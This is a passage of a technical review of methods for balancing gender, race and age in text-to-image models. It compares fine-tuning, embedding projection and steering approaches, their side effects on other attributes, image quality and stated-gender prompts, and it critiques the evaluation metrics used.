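The stricter target leaves little evidence for each group, because training used batches of 40 images, or about five faces per group once gender and race were balanced. If the loss draws random age labels for each group separately, the oldest-looking of five faces gets the label "old" in 76% of draws, and the three youngest-looking get "young" in at least 90%. These four faces pass the confidence threshold of 0.7 and get age targets, but the second-oldest falls below it and gets none. A group missing from the batch gets no age correction.

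| Model | Average share of old people | Standard deviation across occupations | Gender disparity | Race disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.2% | 26.3 points | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Balanced for gender and race | 14.7% | 21.6 points | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Also aligned for age | 24.8% | 9.1 points | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Balancing gender and race made the people in the images younger on average, even though the loss used for that balancing had no age term. Adding an age target brought the share of old people to almost exactly 25%, without making gender or race less balanced. It also made the ages of the people shown more similar across occupations, whereas the original model had, for example, drawn only old senators.

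However, these results don't show whether the conditional target achieved its purpose. They give the share of old people for each occupation, but not for each combination of gender and race. The old people who make up the 24.8% could still be mostly men. Checking this would require the share of old people in each of the eight gender and race groups.

### Why correcting race can change gender

When Shen and colleagues balanced race alone, the race disparity fell from 0.42 to 0.12, but the gender disparity rose from 0.67 to 0.74, which is like moving from an 84–16 gender split to 87–13. Balancing gender alone had little effect on the race disparity, which went from 0.42 to 0.44.

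A simple sum shows how a side effect like this can arise:

share of women = Σ (share of each race × share of women within that race)

Suppose 90% of the doctors a model generates are white, and women make up 18% of the white doctors but only 12% of the others. Women are then 17.4% of the total. If training cuts the white share to 25% without changing the share of women within either group, women fall to 13.5% of the total. The model was always less likely to generate women among its Asian, Black and Indian doctors, but it generated so few of these doctors that the total barely reflected the difference.

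The 0.07 rise in gender disparity may not be reliable. Disparity varies widely among the 50 test occupations, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.3, so a few of them could account for the change in the average. The same caution applies to the fall in the share of old people.

Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, looked for side effects among eight attributes, including gender, age, ethnicity, clothing, emotion and body type. They used ITI-GEN, which learns additions to the prompt from reference images, to balance one attribute at a time for 26 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4. In 29.4% of cases, another attribute moved further from an even mix. This figure counts any worsening, however slight. Even if the corrections had no effect on other attributes, random variation between batches could make those attributes look worse up to half the time.

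Large effects on particular prompts are more convincing. Shukla and colleagues predict them with a tool called BiasConnect, which in effect works out the sum above. To predict how balancing ethnicity would affect the gender of athletes, it generates images from prompts that name each ethnicity, combines them in equal numbers and has a model that answers questions about images label the gender. The result is

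sensitivity = distance from an even mix before − distance after

For two genders, this distance is the same as the disparity score. The result for athletes was −0.40, as large as a shift from a 70–30 split to 90–10, and the images of South Asian athletes showed mostly men. For musicians in FLUX.1-dev, the tool predicted that balancing gender would skew age. These forecasts had an average correlation of 0.65 with the results of actual corrections by ITI-GEN, so they are useful as warnings but not as exact predictions.

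Correcting one attribute can also improve the balance of another. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, varying librarians' clothes was predicted to make their emotions more varied too, because librarians in informal clothes looked happier. Shukla and colleagues use such links in InterMit, a procedure that corrects one attribute, measures all the others again and then chooses the next. It stops when the average remaining imbalance, weighted by the user's priorities, falls below 0.35.

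That average can also hide a large disparity in one attribute. For lawyers, the user weighted gender and emotion equally. InterMit corrected only emotion and stopped at an average disparity of 0.33, which would allow a gender disparity as high as 0.66.

### Balancing several attributes together

Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, propose a measure that looks for the worst mismatch between the generated images and a reference set. The reference can be a balanced collection of photographs or population statistics, so the target need not be equal shares. The measure is

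MPR = the largest value, over all allowed questions c, of |average of c in the generated images − average of c in the reference|

In the version for combinations, a yes counts as +1 and a no as −1. The allowed questions determine what the measure can detect. In the table of young women and old men, "Is this a woman?" averages 0 in both the generated images and a balanced reference, so the mismatch is 0. "Is this a young woman or an old man?" averages 1 in the generated images and 0 in the reference, a mismatch of 1. Jung and colleagues build such questions with decision trees, which check one attribute after another. A tree of depth one can test only single attributes, while a tree of depth three can combine gender, age and race.

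Turning this measure into a training loss is awkward because the worst question keeps changing. The model might first correct gender, then switch to race and lose its progress on gender. Jung and colleagues therefore store recent questions and recent images, and add up the mismatches for all of them:

loss = Σ over stored questions |generated average − reference average| + λ × change from the original images

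The last term compares images using CLIP and DINO, as in Shen and colleagues' loss, and the method also uses their adjusted gradient. The following scores are averages over occupations such as chef, nurse and taxi driver, and a score of zero means a perfect match.

| Method | Attributes it balances | Score for gender | Score for gender, age and race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.18 | 1.89 |
| UCE, which edits the model's weights | Gender | 0.80 | 1.56 |
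| Fair Diffusion | Gender | 0.27 | 1.32 |
| ITI-GEN | All three | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Jung and colleagues | All three | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Fair Diffusion removed most of the gender mismatch but left most of the total mismatch. In a separate test on pictures of a CEO, UCE did worse than the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 when race was included.

The scores in the table may not capture combinations of attributes. With yes-or-no questions and a reference of about half men and half women, the gender score can't go much above 1, even for a model that draws only female nurses, but the unmodified model scored 1.18. The table therefore probably uses another version of the score that Jung and colleagues define, which replaces the yes-or-no questions with weighted sums of the attributes. The average of a weighted sum depends only on the average of each attribute, so an even mix of young women and old men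 would get a perfect score unless each combination had its own entry in the sum. The results are still good evidence that one loss can balance three attributes at once.

Onoda and colleagues explicitly reward combinations of race and gender. They use five racial categories and two genders, which gives ten combinations, and multiply each face's race and gender scores. A face that scores 0.6 for "Black" and 0.7 for "woman" gets 0.42 for "Black woman". The ten combinations became more balanced according to all three of their classifiers. But more groups are harder to represent in a small set of images. Even a generator that produced all ten equally often would include all of them in only 7% of 16-image batches.

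In *FairFlow*, Chen and colleagues object that fine-tuning requires another round of training for every new fairness constraint, and they steer the model during sampling instead.

### What broad categories hide

Balancing combinations doesn't help people whose group isn't one of the target classes. Shen and colleagues put White, Middle Eastern and Latino faces into one class, and East Asian and Southeast Asian faces into another. Black and Indian were the other two classes, and each of the four had a target of 25%.

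A model could meet that target with 25% white, 25% East Asian, 25% Black and 25% Indian faces, and never generate anyone Middle Eastern, Latino or Southeast Asian. The disparity would be zero across the four classes, but 0.14, half the maximum, across all seven categories. Even if the model evenly divided the class that merges white, Middle Eastern and Latino people, each group would get 8.3% of the images, a third of the share for Black people.

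Merging categories can also hide an overshoot. In the race training by Onoda and colleagues, white faces became much rarer while Latino faces rose further above their target. A class combining the two would have shown only a fall from 81% to 58%, which looks like progress. But finer categories help only if someone can label them consistently.

Gender had two categories, so the loss could not include a target for non-binary people. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, citing the lack of public datasets and the difficulty of deciding what a non-binary person should look like in a picture. They make a similar point about people of mixed race.

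### Groups that a generator marks with stereotypes

Many groups have no reliable visible sign, so deciding what a group should look like is a general problem. Jung and colleagues examined pictures of people with disabilities from three versions of Stable Diffusion, none of them tuned for fairness, and compared the share of wheelchair users with statistics from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Wheelchair use was the largest single mismatch for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, and the scores imply that wheelchair users were over-represented by about 25 and 28 percentage points, respectively. Many people with hearing, visual or cognitive disabilities look no different from anyone else in a photograph, so a wheelchair is an easy way for a generator to make a disability visible. Tuning toward a target number of disabled people could reward a model for adding more wheelchairs.

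Sexual orientation is an even clearer case. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) gave 1,002 AI-generated faces to OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. They asked the models to make each person look gay or straight, along with one of four racial or ethnic labels. In a small pilot, the models sometimes added rainbow pins, flags or a romantic partner, so the researchers prohibited symbols and extra people in the main experiment, leaving the models with subtler cues.

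Gemini refused almost none of these requests, and GPT refused between 17% and 30%, depending on the source of the faces. But both consistently refused to say whether a person in a photo was gay or straight, usually explaining that sexual orientation can't be determined from appearance.

To find out whether the edits followed a pattern, Datta and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the "gay" images from the "straight" ones. The classifiers were 83–84% accurate on Gemini's images and 87–88% accurate on GPT's. Accuracy was about 50%, the level expected if the images looked alike, when they compared two halves of the same set. Datta and colleagues then traced the decisions of a similar classifier to regions of the face. Hair accounted for about 49% of the evidence in faces that looked female and 22–27% in faces that looked male, which they connect to an old stereotype about lesbians and short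 hair.

The stereotypes also carried over into text. When GPT and Gemini wrote character sketches from the edited pictures, without being told what the edit had been, they mentioned jobs in fashion and theatre more often for the "gay" images. In *AI models alter faces to give people stereotypical ‘gay,’ ‘straight’ or ‘criminal’ features*, KhudaBukhsh notes that the source of these visual stereotypes is unclear.

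The study did not test fairness tuning. Its prompts also requested the change directly, and a model can hardly make someone "look gay" without altering their appearance, so the results don't show how often generators use such cues for a neutral prompt. They are most relevant to methods that create variety by adding a group's name to some prompts. If a developer wanted one person in ten to be gay and added the word "gay" to a tenth of the prompts, these generators might well meet that target by changing people's hair or adding rainbow pins. A classifier trained on similar pictures would show the target as met, and it would label a gay person without those features as straight.

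## What does balancing cost in image quality?

A model can meet its demographic target and still produce worse images, with waxy skin, muddled backgrounds or nurses who are no longer recognizable as nurses. Fairness studies mostly check for such damage with automatic scores, but some of these scores fall whenever the people in the images change, even if image quality stays the same.

### What the scores measure

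| Measure | What it does |
|---|---|
| Prompt score | Uses CLIP to compare an image with its prompt |
| Similarity to the original | Uses CLIP or DINO to compare an image with the one the untuned model makes from the same prompt and noise |
| FID | Compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real photographs |
| MUSIQ | Predicts how people would rate the quality of a single image |

The prompt score averaged 0.39 both before and after Shen and colleagues balanced gender, so by this measure balancing did not reduce quality. But the score also reflects CLIP's associations. *DebFilter* turned some generated men into women, and the new images matched a prompt like "A female sheriff" better than the neutral prompt. Images that still showed men tended to match the neutral prompt best. A slightly lower prompt score after balancing may therefore mean only that CLIP associates the job with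 men.

A steady prompt score is also weak evidence that image quality has held up. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), a study of cultural bias in image generators, edited images in five steps. Human quality ratings fell by 44.2% on average, while the prompt score rose slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2.

Similarity to the original is the most misleading of these measures, because it penalises the change that the developer wanted. To go from 84 men and 16 women to an even split, a model has to replace a man with a woman in 34 of every 100 images. If the unchanged images scored 0.9 and the changed ones 0.6, the average would be 0.80 even if every image were flawless.

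Shen and colleagues' results fit this. CLIP similarity was 0.77 after they balanced gender, 0.73 after race and 0.67 after both. Race needed more changes than gender. If the original racial disparity of 0.42 came from one dominant group, with the other three equal, that group made up 88% of the images. Balancing then meant changing 63 of every 100 people.

DebiasVL scored only 0.63 in the same comparison, although it made the gender skew worse, so a low similarity score doesn't mean that balancing worked, either. Images can also be damaged and still score high, as the skin problems from U-Net tuning showed.

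FID doesn't rely on a comparison with the original model, but it has other problems. *EMoE* (2025) points out that FID needs many images and doesn't measure whether they match their prompts. FID also depends on which photographs are used as the reference. If half of them show women, a generator that draws mostly men can improve its FID by drawing more women, even if no single picture looks better.

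Scores for visual appeal can also miss a failure to follow the prompt. *EMoE* gave a generator prompts in Finnish, which it handled unreliably. The images averaged 5.9 on a 10-point aesthetic scale, but ImageReward, which takes the prompt into account, gave them −2.1.

### Removing gender can remove meaning

Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, leave the generator alone and edit the numbers that the text encoder produces. Their method has five steps:

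1. Encode a small set of prompts labelled by group, such as "a lady playing computer".
2. Average the embeddings for each group to find the directions in which the groups differ.
3. Choose a limited number of directions to keep, by minimising −(variation kept) + λ × (group differences kept).
4. Project each new prompt onto those directions and discard the rest.
5. Add back a random amount of one group's characteristics.

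The last step is

new embedding = projected embedding + ε × δ × v

where v points from the average of all the prompts towards the average for one group, δ is a random value taken from that group's real prompts, and ε sets the strength. Without this noise, faces could come out too neutral. In one example, a male firefighter was clean-shaven without the noise and bearded with it.

The projection can remove meaning because the directions for gender and profession can overlap. If most captions about nurses described women, the embedding of "nurse" may point partly towards "woman". Removing that part also removes some of what distinguishes a nurse from a doctor or a patient. Limiting the number of directions discards further detail, whether or not it relates to demographics. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully separate bias from meaning when the two are entangled.

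They kept between 200 and 2,000 directions. Keeping fewer generally improved the balance but lowered the prompt score and MUSIQ. Raising the noise strength from 0 to 1 involved a similar trade-off. When they corrected gender and race together, the backgrounds and styles of their CEO portraits also became inconsistent.

Correcting the gender balance for 100 occupations in Stable Diffusion 3 raised the fairness score, which is 1 for equal shares and 0 when only one group appears, from 0.17 to 0.56. For two genders, this score equals 1 minus the disparity score, so the change is like going from a 92–8 split to 72–28. The MUSIQ image-quality score fell from 0.574 to 0.541, and the prompt score fell from 0.785 to 0.771.

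Both drops are more than ten times the standard deviation that Fu and colleagues report across ten random seeds, which was about 0.003 for MUSIQ and 0.001 for the prompt score. This contradicts their description of quality changes of this size as comparable to random variation.

One comparison suggests that the loss of image quality was not simply a result of better balance. Without the projection, fairness was 0.14 and the MUSIQ image-quality score was 0.63. With the projection and undirected random noise, MUSIQ fell to 0.56, but fairness was only 0.17, so the mix of people hardly changed.

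Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, try to protect the profession explicitly. They make a quick preview from each random start, use CLIP to rank the previews from most male-looking to most female-looking, and assign half of them to each gender. While the full image forms, the program repeatedly estimates the finished picture and adjusts the prompt's embedding to reduce

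loss = mismatch with the assigned gender + mismatch with the original prompt + size of the adjustment

with a weight on each term. In tests on six professions in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the gender term alone cut the imbalance from 0.82 to 0.27 but lowered the prompt score from 29.9 to 28.7. With all three terms, the prompt score was 30.1 and the imbalance 0.25. Preserving the profession did not make the genders any less balanced.

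The prompt score improves partly because CLIP both steers the images and scores them. Training and testing with a single attribute classifier has the same weakness. The method also takes 37 seconds per image instead of 3.

### Similar balance, different damage

Tests of FairFlow, which steers the transformer backbone directly, suggest that methods can reach a similar demographic split with different amounts of damage to image quality. The even split itself therefore doesn't seem to cause the damage.

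To decide where to steer, Chen and colleagues ran pairs of prompts that named the same occupation but a different gender or race, using the same noise. They copied the output of one layer from one run into the other and checked how far the picture moved towards its counterpart. A few layers had much more influence than the rest, so they chose four in FLUX.1-dev and six in Stable Diffusion 3. For each of these layers they learned a vector, which the program adds early in sampling:

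steered signal = signal + α × vector

The program then rescales the result to its original length, so that later layers receive signals of a familiar size.

The table shows their results for gender on 100 occupations. The shares of the rarer gender are conversions from the fairness score.

| Generator | Method | Rarer gender | Prompt score | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | None | 6% | 0.707 | 0.749 |
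| | FairImagen | 9% | 0.682 | 0.719 |
| | Fair Diffusion | 32% | 0.583 | 0.484 |
| | FairFlow | 30% | 0.696 | 0.739 |
| FLUX.1-dev | None | 4% | 0.712 | 0.735 |
| | FairImagen | 12% | 0.706 | 0.728 |
| | Fair Diffusion | 12% | 0.685 | 0.740 |
| | FairFlow | 30% | 0.704 | 0.725 |

On Stable Diffusion 3, Fair Diffusion and FairFlow produced almost the same gender balance. Fair Diffusion lowered the original MUSIQ score, a measure of image quality, by 35% and FairFlow lowered it by about 1%, so the even gender target can't explain the difference in quality loss.

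Fu and colleagues' simplest comparison supports the same conclusion. When they wrote a group into each prompt by hand, Stable Diffusion 3 produced a gender split of about 63–37, and its MUSIQ score rose slightly, from 0.574 to 0.586. Both results were better than those of their own method.

FairFlow's rivals may not have been run with their best settings, though, so their figures call for some caution. FairImagen did far worse here than in its developers' own test on the same generator, where the rarer gender reached 28%.

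Chen and colleagues also combine fairness and quality into one trade-off score, which hides much of the damage to image quality. On Stable Diffusion 3, Fair Diffusion badly degraded the images but still scored 0.69, close to FairFlow's 0.74. FairImagen, which left the images much more intact, scored only 0.29. Fairness varies much more between methods than quality does, so it dominates the combined score.

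Average quality can also hide a difference between groups. Kim and colleagues used CLIP to score how well Stable Diffusion 1.5's images matched their prompts, and measured the gap between scores for images of men and women. The gap was 1.90 in the original model and 3.25 with Fair Diffusion, so balancing may make pictures of one gender less accurate. The uncertainty is large, at 0.67 and 1.15 respectively, and CLIP's own gender associations could account for part of the gap.

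The target still matters, however, because balancing every combination of gender and race is harder than balancing gender alone. With the same steering strength on Stable Diffusion 3, FairFlow's MUSIQ score was 0.739 when balancing gender and 0.736 when balancing race, but 0.670 when balancing the combinations.

### How hard to push, and where

Chen and colleagues varied the strength and the choice of layers on Stable Diffusion 3. Each cell gives the fairness score, then MUSIQ.

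| Version | Gender | Race | Gender and race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker push | 0.47, 0.72 | 0.40, 0.74 | 0.41, 0.70 |
| Default | 0.60, 0.74 | 0.66, 0.74 | 0.49, 0.67 |
| Stronger push | 0.62, 0.66 | 0.60, 0.72 | 0.34, 0.55 |
| Random layers | 0.43, 0.75 | 0.51, 0.74 | 0.40, 0.74 |

For gender, the stronger push improved balance only slightly and greatly reduced image quality. For race, and for gender and race together, it worsened both balance and quality. Some groups may have overshot their target shares, or the faces may have become too distorted for the classifier to label correctly. The fairness score doesn't show which explanation is correct.

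The chosen layers, which Chen and colleagues present as the best place to steer, are best for balance, but steering random layers preserved image quality better. For gender and race together, steering random layers gave almost the same fairness as weaker steering of the chosen layers, but a higher MUSIQ score (0.74 versus 0.70). The advantage of the chosen layers seems to be more control over who appears in the images.

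*Debias Anything* (2026) gives clearer evidence that it matters where the correction is applied. It applied the same fairness correction either to the narrowest layer of the U-Net or directly to the pixels, and measured imbalance in whether people wore glasses. At equal strength, correcting the narrowest layer reduced the imbalance from 0.61 to 0.38 and improved FID from 16.2 to 11.6 (lower is better). Correcting the pixels barely reduced the imbalance, to 0.59, and worsened FID to 18.6.

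Image quality there also depended on the weight, and was best at 200. Raising the weight to 600 reduced the imbalance by only another 0.16, while FID rose from 11.6 to 21.2. Glasses are not a demographic attribute, and the experiment used one random seed, but the pattern is similar to FairFlow's in that, past a certain point, small gains in balance come with large losses in quality.

### Prompts that needed no correction

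A correction can also damage images in which gender and race are not at issue. Shen and colleagues tested for this with 19 prompts chosen at random from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' Stable Diffusion prompts. The prompts included a dinosaur in New York and a squirrel in the style of the Mona Lisa. For each prompt, the researchers made six images with the original model and six with the model tuned for gender and race, using the same noise for both.

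Most pairs looked very similar, and the tuned model still followed the prompts. But one portrait had an unnatural facial texture, and the cartoons were noisier for two prompts and slightly noisier for a third. The tuning changed the text encoder but not the U-Net, so leaving the U-Net unchanged does not prevent every texture problem.

The lead author was the only person who judged the images, and warned that the observations might not generalise. The original model sometimes made unnatural images too, so it is hard to attribute any single flaw to the tuning. The sample is also small. If tuning visibly harmed the images for four of the 19 prompts, the true rate could be from about 6% to 46%. A blind comparison by several people would be stronger evidence than a longer list of examples.

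Chen and colleagues ran a larger but entirely automatic test of FairFlow, with 200 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They made one image per caption and calculated

relative quality = √(prompt score ratio × MUSIQ ratio)

where each ratio divides the steered model's score by the original's. For gender or race alone, the result was at least 0.99 on both generators. For the two together, it was 0.976 on FLUX.1-dev and 0.943 on Stable Diffusion 3. The cost is small on average, though an average over 200 images could include a few that steering had ruined.

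### When balancing improves the images

Several studies report better quality after balancing. In the *HoloFair* tests, Fair-GRPO gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium the best FID of the methods compared, while PickScore, a model of human preferences, stayed level or rose slightly. Kim and colleagues' gender correction improved FID from 259 to 226.

That second improvement is hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues used 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a dataset that its creators balanced by race, gender and age, so generating a more even mix of people could improve FID by itself. With a different prompt wording, FID worsened from 275 to 304. But that test was supposed to use Stable Diffusion 2.1, and all its scores for the uncorrected model are identical to those listed elsewhere for version 1.5. The comparison may therefore mix two generators.

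Human judgments provide better evidence. For *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023) wrote roughly 89,000 prompts that combined 57 ethnicities and 170 professions with different genders, ages, clothes and places. They generated an image for each prompt with SDXL, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on those images. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's faces 64.1% of the time and found its images more photorealistic 55.1% of the time. Its prompt score on COCO captions hardly changed.

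This shows that a model can produce more diverse and better images, but not that the diversity improved them. SDXL is a newer and stronger generator, and the older model may have improved by learning from its better images. Esposito and colleagues credit the high-quality training data for the improvement. Separating the two effects would require tuning the same model on SDXL images that keep the original demographic skew.

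The model that people preferred also overcorrected, raising the share of women among the people in its images from 31% to 61%. Esposito and colleagues judged fairness by whether the ratio of women to men was at least 0.8, with no upper limit, so the new ratio of 1.57 passed. When they left the words for ethnicity and gender in the training captions, women made up 47%.

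## Does balancing spill over to prompts that name a person or state a group?

A model tuned for demographic balance can produce sharp images that show the wrong person. The prompt "a male nurse" specifies a gender and "Taylor Swift" specifies a particular person, so the tuned model should behave like the original in depicting that gender or person.

Balancing can cause two kinds of error on these prompts. The model may draw the wrong group, such as a woman for "a male nurse", which anyone labelling the images can count. It may also lose a named person's likeness. A picture of a named man might show someone of the right gender, race and age who no longer looks like him, and an attribute classifier would miss the error.

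### Why a correction for "doctor" reaches "male doctor"

Fine-tuning changes weights that every prompt uses. With LoRA, a layer that used to compute W × x now computes

output = (W + ΔW) × x

where x stands for the numbers that represent the prompt. Training on neutral prompts determines ΔW, but the same ΔW also multiplies the numbers for "male doctor". The two prompts have similar numbers, so a change that moves "doctor" towards women will probably move "male doctor" the same way. The image then shows a man only if the word "male" outweighs the push.

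A fixed prefix has the same problem because its soft tokens go in front of every prompt. A developer could drop the prefix or switch off the LoRA matrices when a prompt states a gender, but the system would first have to recognise such prompts.

Projection methods can erase the stated gender directly. Suppose the embedding of "male doctor" is the embedding of "doctor" plus m, and that of "female doctor" is the same embedding plus f. If m and f lie entirely along the directions that the projection P removes, then

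P × "male doctor" = P × "female doctor" = P × "doctor"

and the backbone receives identical instructions for all three. Real embeddings are less tidy, so some of the gender usually survives.

### How much of a stated gender survives

*SANER* measured this in Stable Diffusion 2.1 with three text encoders: the original, one corrected with debiasVL's projection method, and one corrected with SANER's own method. The study added "female" or "male" to the occupation in prompts like "A photo of a doctor", generated 100 images per prompt, and had people label the gender in each image. The first results column shows the average share of the more common gender, converted from the study's bias score.

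| Text encoder | Neutral prompts: more common gender | "Female" kept | "Male" kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Projection | 83% | 58% | 79% |
| *SANER* | 78% | 100% | 100% |

With the projection, women appeared in 58% of the images for "female" prompts and 21% of those for "male" prompts, a gap of 37 percentage points. The gap was 100 points with the original encoder, so the projection removed almost two-thirds of the gender word's effect. It barely improved the results for neutral prompts. Most of the errors were men in images for "female" prompts, 42% of which showed men. This fits the drift towards male faces in earlier tests of debiasVL.

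*SANER* avoids this by training a small network that adds a correction to the encoder's output. The training data are 170,624 captions that mention people, and each caption goes through four steps:

1. Replace the gendered words, so that "A woman is eating salad" becomes "A person is eating salad".
2. Write a female and a male version of the caption.
3. Adjust the network so that the corrected "person" caption is equally similar to both versions.
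4. Penalise any change to the embedding of the original caption, which still contains "woman".

The loss combines these aims:

loss = imbalance between the two versions + 0.1 × change to the original caption + 0.0001 × mismatch between captions and their images

The network processes every prompt, including those that state a gender. Nothing turns it off for those prompts, so it has to learn from the fourth step to leave "woman" and "man" unchanged.

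The fourth step also resists changes to original captions that never mentioned a gender, which may be one reason the correction is modest. When *LightFair* applied this method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gender disparity fell only from 0.73 to 0.52. A weak correction is less likely to override a stated gender, so a stronger one might not get the same perfect scores. *SANER* also trained without the penalty on changed captions, but tested the effect on image search and object recognition, not on stated gender.

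### Switching the correction off

Gaintseva and colleagues use an explicit switch, which they call a gate. Their method, EquiSteer, chooses a gender at random for each image and adds a stored vector for that gender to the outputs of the cross-attention layers. Before doing so, it checks one of these layers at the first denoising step:

score = the largest dot product, over all positions in the image, between the layer's output and the vector for a gender

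threshold = (average score for specified prompts + average score for neutral prompts) ÷ 2

If the score for either gender exceeds its threshold, the program treats the gender as stated and generates the image without steering.

The parts of the method were tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 for eight professions, with 1,000 images for each neutral prompt and 300 for each specified one. "Erasing" means removing any existing gender signal before adding the chosen one.

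| Version | Neutral prompts: more common gender | "Female" kept, at most | "Male" kept, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a gender | 66.5% | 98.1% | 87.9% |
| Erase, then add | 59.5% | 89.4% | 73.0% |
| Erase and add, with the gate | 55.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% |

The last two columns are upper limits because the study reports each share's distance from one half. A prompt for a male nurse that produced 80% women would get the same score as one that produced 80% men.

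Without the gate, erasing improved the balance on neutral prompts but caused more errors on specified ones. Adding the gate removed most of those errors. It also brought the outputs for neutral prompts closer to an even split, which is hard to explain, since a gate can only turn steering off.

A gate doesn't have to be perfect to get scores like these. Leaving aside the original model's own mistakes,

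error rate with the gate = share of images the gate misses × error rate without it

If it missed one "male" image in ten, and 27% of those came out wrong, the overall error rate would be only 2.7%. In separate tests, a prompt that stated the attribute scored higher than a neutral one in at least 98.8% of random pairs, for every generator and attribute.

Gaintseva and colleagues report the same overall pattern for two newer generators, SDXL and SANA. But the gate makes one decision for the whole picture, so in "a female doctor talking to a nurse", the word "female" could turn off steering for the nurse as well. They suggest this limitation is the likely reason that, on SANA, EquiSteer reduced the gender imbalance by only 48% for prompts with complex scenes or several people, compared with 79% for the standard prompts.

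### Fine-tuned models without a gate

Gaintseva and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned model from Shen and colleagues in their comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5. When a prompt specified "female", most methods preserved it well, but "male" was harder to preserve. For "male", EquiSteer did about as well as the method they treat as its main rival and better than the others.

This asymmetry makes sense for fine-tuning on occupations. The original model drew mostly men, so training pushed it mainly towards drawing women, which conflicts with prompts that say "male". The projection produced the opposite asymmetry, so testing only one gender can miss most of the errors.

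Shen and colleagues tested the easier case, a prompt that states a gender. They gave "A beautiful painting of woman by Mandy Jurgens, Trending on artstation" to the original model and to the one tuned to balance gender and race in occupation prompts. They made 36 images with each model from the same noise, and the tuned model produced no men.

When a test of n images finds no errors, the highest error rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

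1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

For 36 images, this is about 8%, so the tuned model could draw a man for one in 13 such prompts and still pass.

*LightFair* tested four prompts that state a gender, with 20 images per prompt, and reports no wrong genders. Two prompts were for a male and a female doctor. The others were for a male fantasy character with blue skin and gills, and a "beautiful female supermodel" in an olive dress. Twenty correct images rule out an error rate above about 14% for that prompt. Pooling the two prompts for each gender lowers the limit to about 7%, but only if both have the same error rate, which seems doubtful. The supermodel prompt contains several hints of gender besides the word "female". "A female doctor" is a better test because the original model generated about nine male doctors for every female one. The study did not test prompts for a male nurse or a female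 chief executive, where stereotype and instruction also conflict.

The training in *LightFair* uses prompts that state a gender, unlike that of Shen and colleagues. One part of its loss compares "male doctor" with pictures of male doctors, does the same for women, and penalises any difference between the two similarities. This keeps the match equally good for both genders, but does not penalise matches that are equally poor.

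### Stated race

The "woman" prompt specified a gender but not a race. The training target gave equal shares to four racial groups, and Asian, Black and Indian women all needed to become more common to meet it. After tuning, more of the women were Asian, but Shen and colleagues saw no similar increase in Black or Indian women. This change didn't contradict the prompt, but it shows that training on occupations can unevenly change who appears in a painting even when the prompt names no occupation.

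Few tests use prompts that state a race, such as "a painting of a Black woman". Li and colleagues tested PopAlign with prompts that stated both gender and race, but their combined error rate doesn't separate wrong genders from wrong races. *SANER* trained a version for race and tested it on image search, but its tests of generated images covered only gender.

The gate in EquiSteer appears to detect a stated race, since the 98.8% figure covers race as well as gender. But that figure measures only the gate, not the people in the images. Gaintseva and colleagues also found that CLIP, their usual classifier, missed many members of some racial groups, so an apparent error on "an Indian doctor" could be the classifier's mistake.

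### Named people

Shen and colleagues tried 19 user-written prompts, five of which named a celebrity: the rappers Juice WRLD and Snoop Dogg, the actors Elizabeth Olsen and Alicia Vikander, and the wrestler John Cena. They generated six images per prompt with the tuned model, so the evidence is 30 images. They write that the model could still depict celebrities such as Juice WRLD and Olsen, but that tuning seemed to weaken its ability to depict Snoop Dogg.

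That prompt was a poor test of likeness. It misspelled the name as "snoop doog" and asked for him as an alien from a Ridley Scott film, so even a good image might not look much like him. A real loss of likeness is still plausible, because the tuning changed the text encoder. The U-Net could still be able to draw the same face, but the encoder might no longer produce the embedding needed to generate it.

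The apparent successes are weak evidence too. *LightFair* includes six images each of Cristiano Ronaldo and Taylor Swift from a model tuned for gender, but six good likenesses out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. The paper also describes its results for general prompts as almost identical to the originals. Its method uses the original text encoder for the first quarter of the denoising steps, which should help to preserve the composition. This protects the face less, because facial details mostly form later, after the switch to the tuned encoder.

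Neither study measured likeness. A face-recognition network could do so by converting a generated face and a real photograph of the person into lists of numbers:

likeness = cosine similarity of the two lists

Shen and colleagues already use a network of this kind in their face-realism loss.

Names are also a risk for methods that rely on a gate. Gaintseva and colleagues set their thresholds using prompts that state the attribute and tested them on prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor". "Taylor Swift" contains no gender word. If its score fell below the threshold, EquiSteer would treat the prompt as neutral and steer about half the images towards a man. The name might carry a strong enough gender signal to prevent this, but that needs testing. (Roles and historical periods that imply a group raise a similar problem.)

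### A sound test

A better test would compare the two models on the same specified prompts:

1. Write prompts that state each gender and each racial group, for occupations where the original model often shows that group and for others where it rarely does. Use both the training template and new wordings.
2. Generate the images with both models from the same noise and with the same sampler settings.
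3. Have people label the images without knowing which model made them.
4. For each group, count the images that were right before tuning and wrong afterwards ("broken"), and those that went from wrong to right ("repaired").

The added error for a group is then

added error = (broken − repaired) ÷ number of pairs

Developers need the original model's images because that model may already fail to follow some instructions, as Qwen-Image did when it drew men for "a woman mover". Without those images, they would attribute the original model's mistakes to tuning. Using the same noise for both models also shows how each image changed, so developers can see what went wrong in the broken ones.

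Finding no errors in 300 images from a prompt would rule out an error rate above about 1% for that prompt, but far fewer images are enough to reveal a serious problem.

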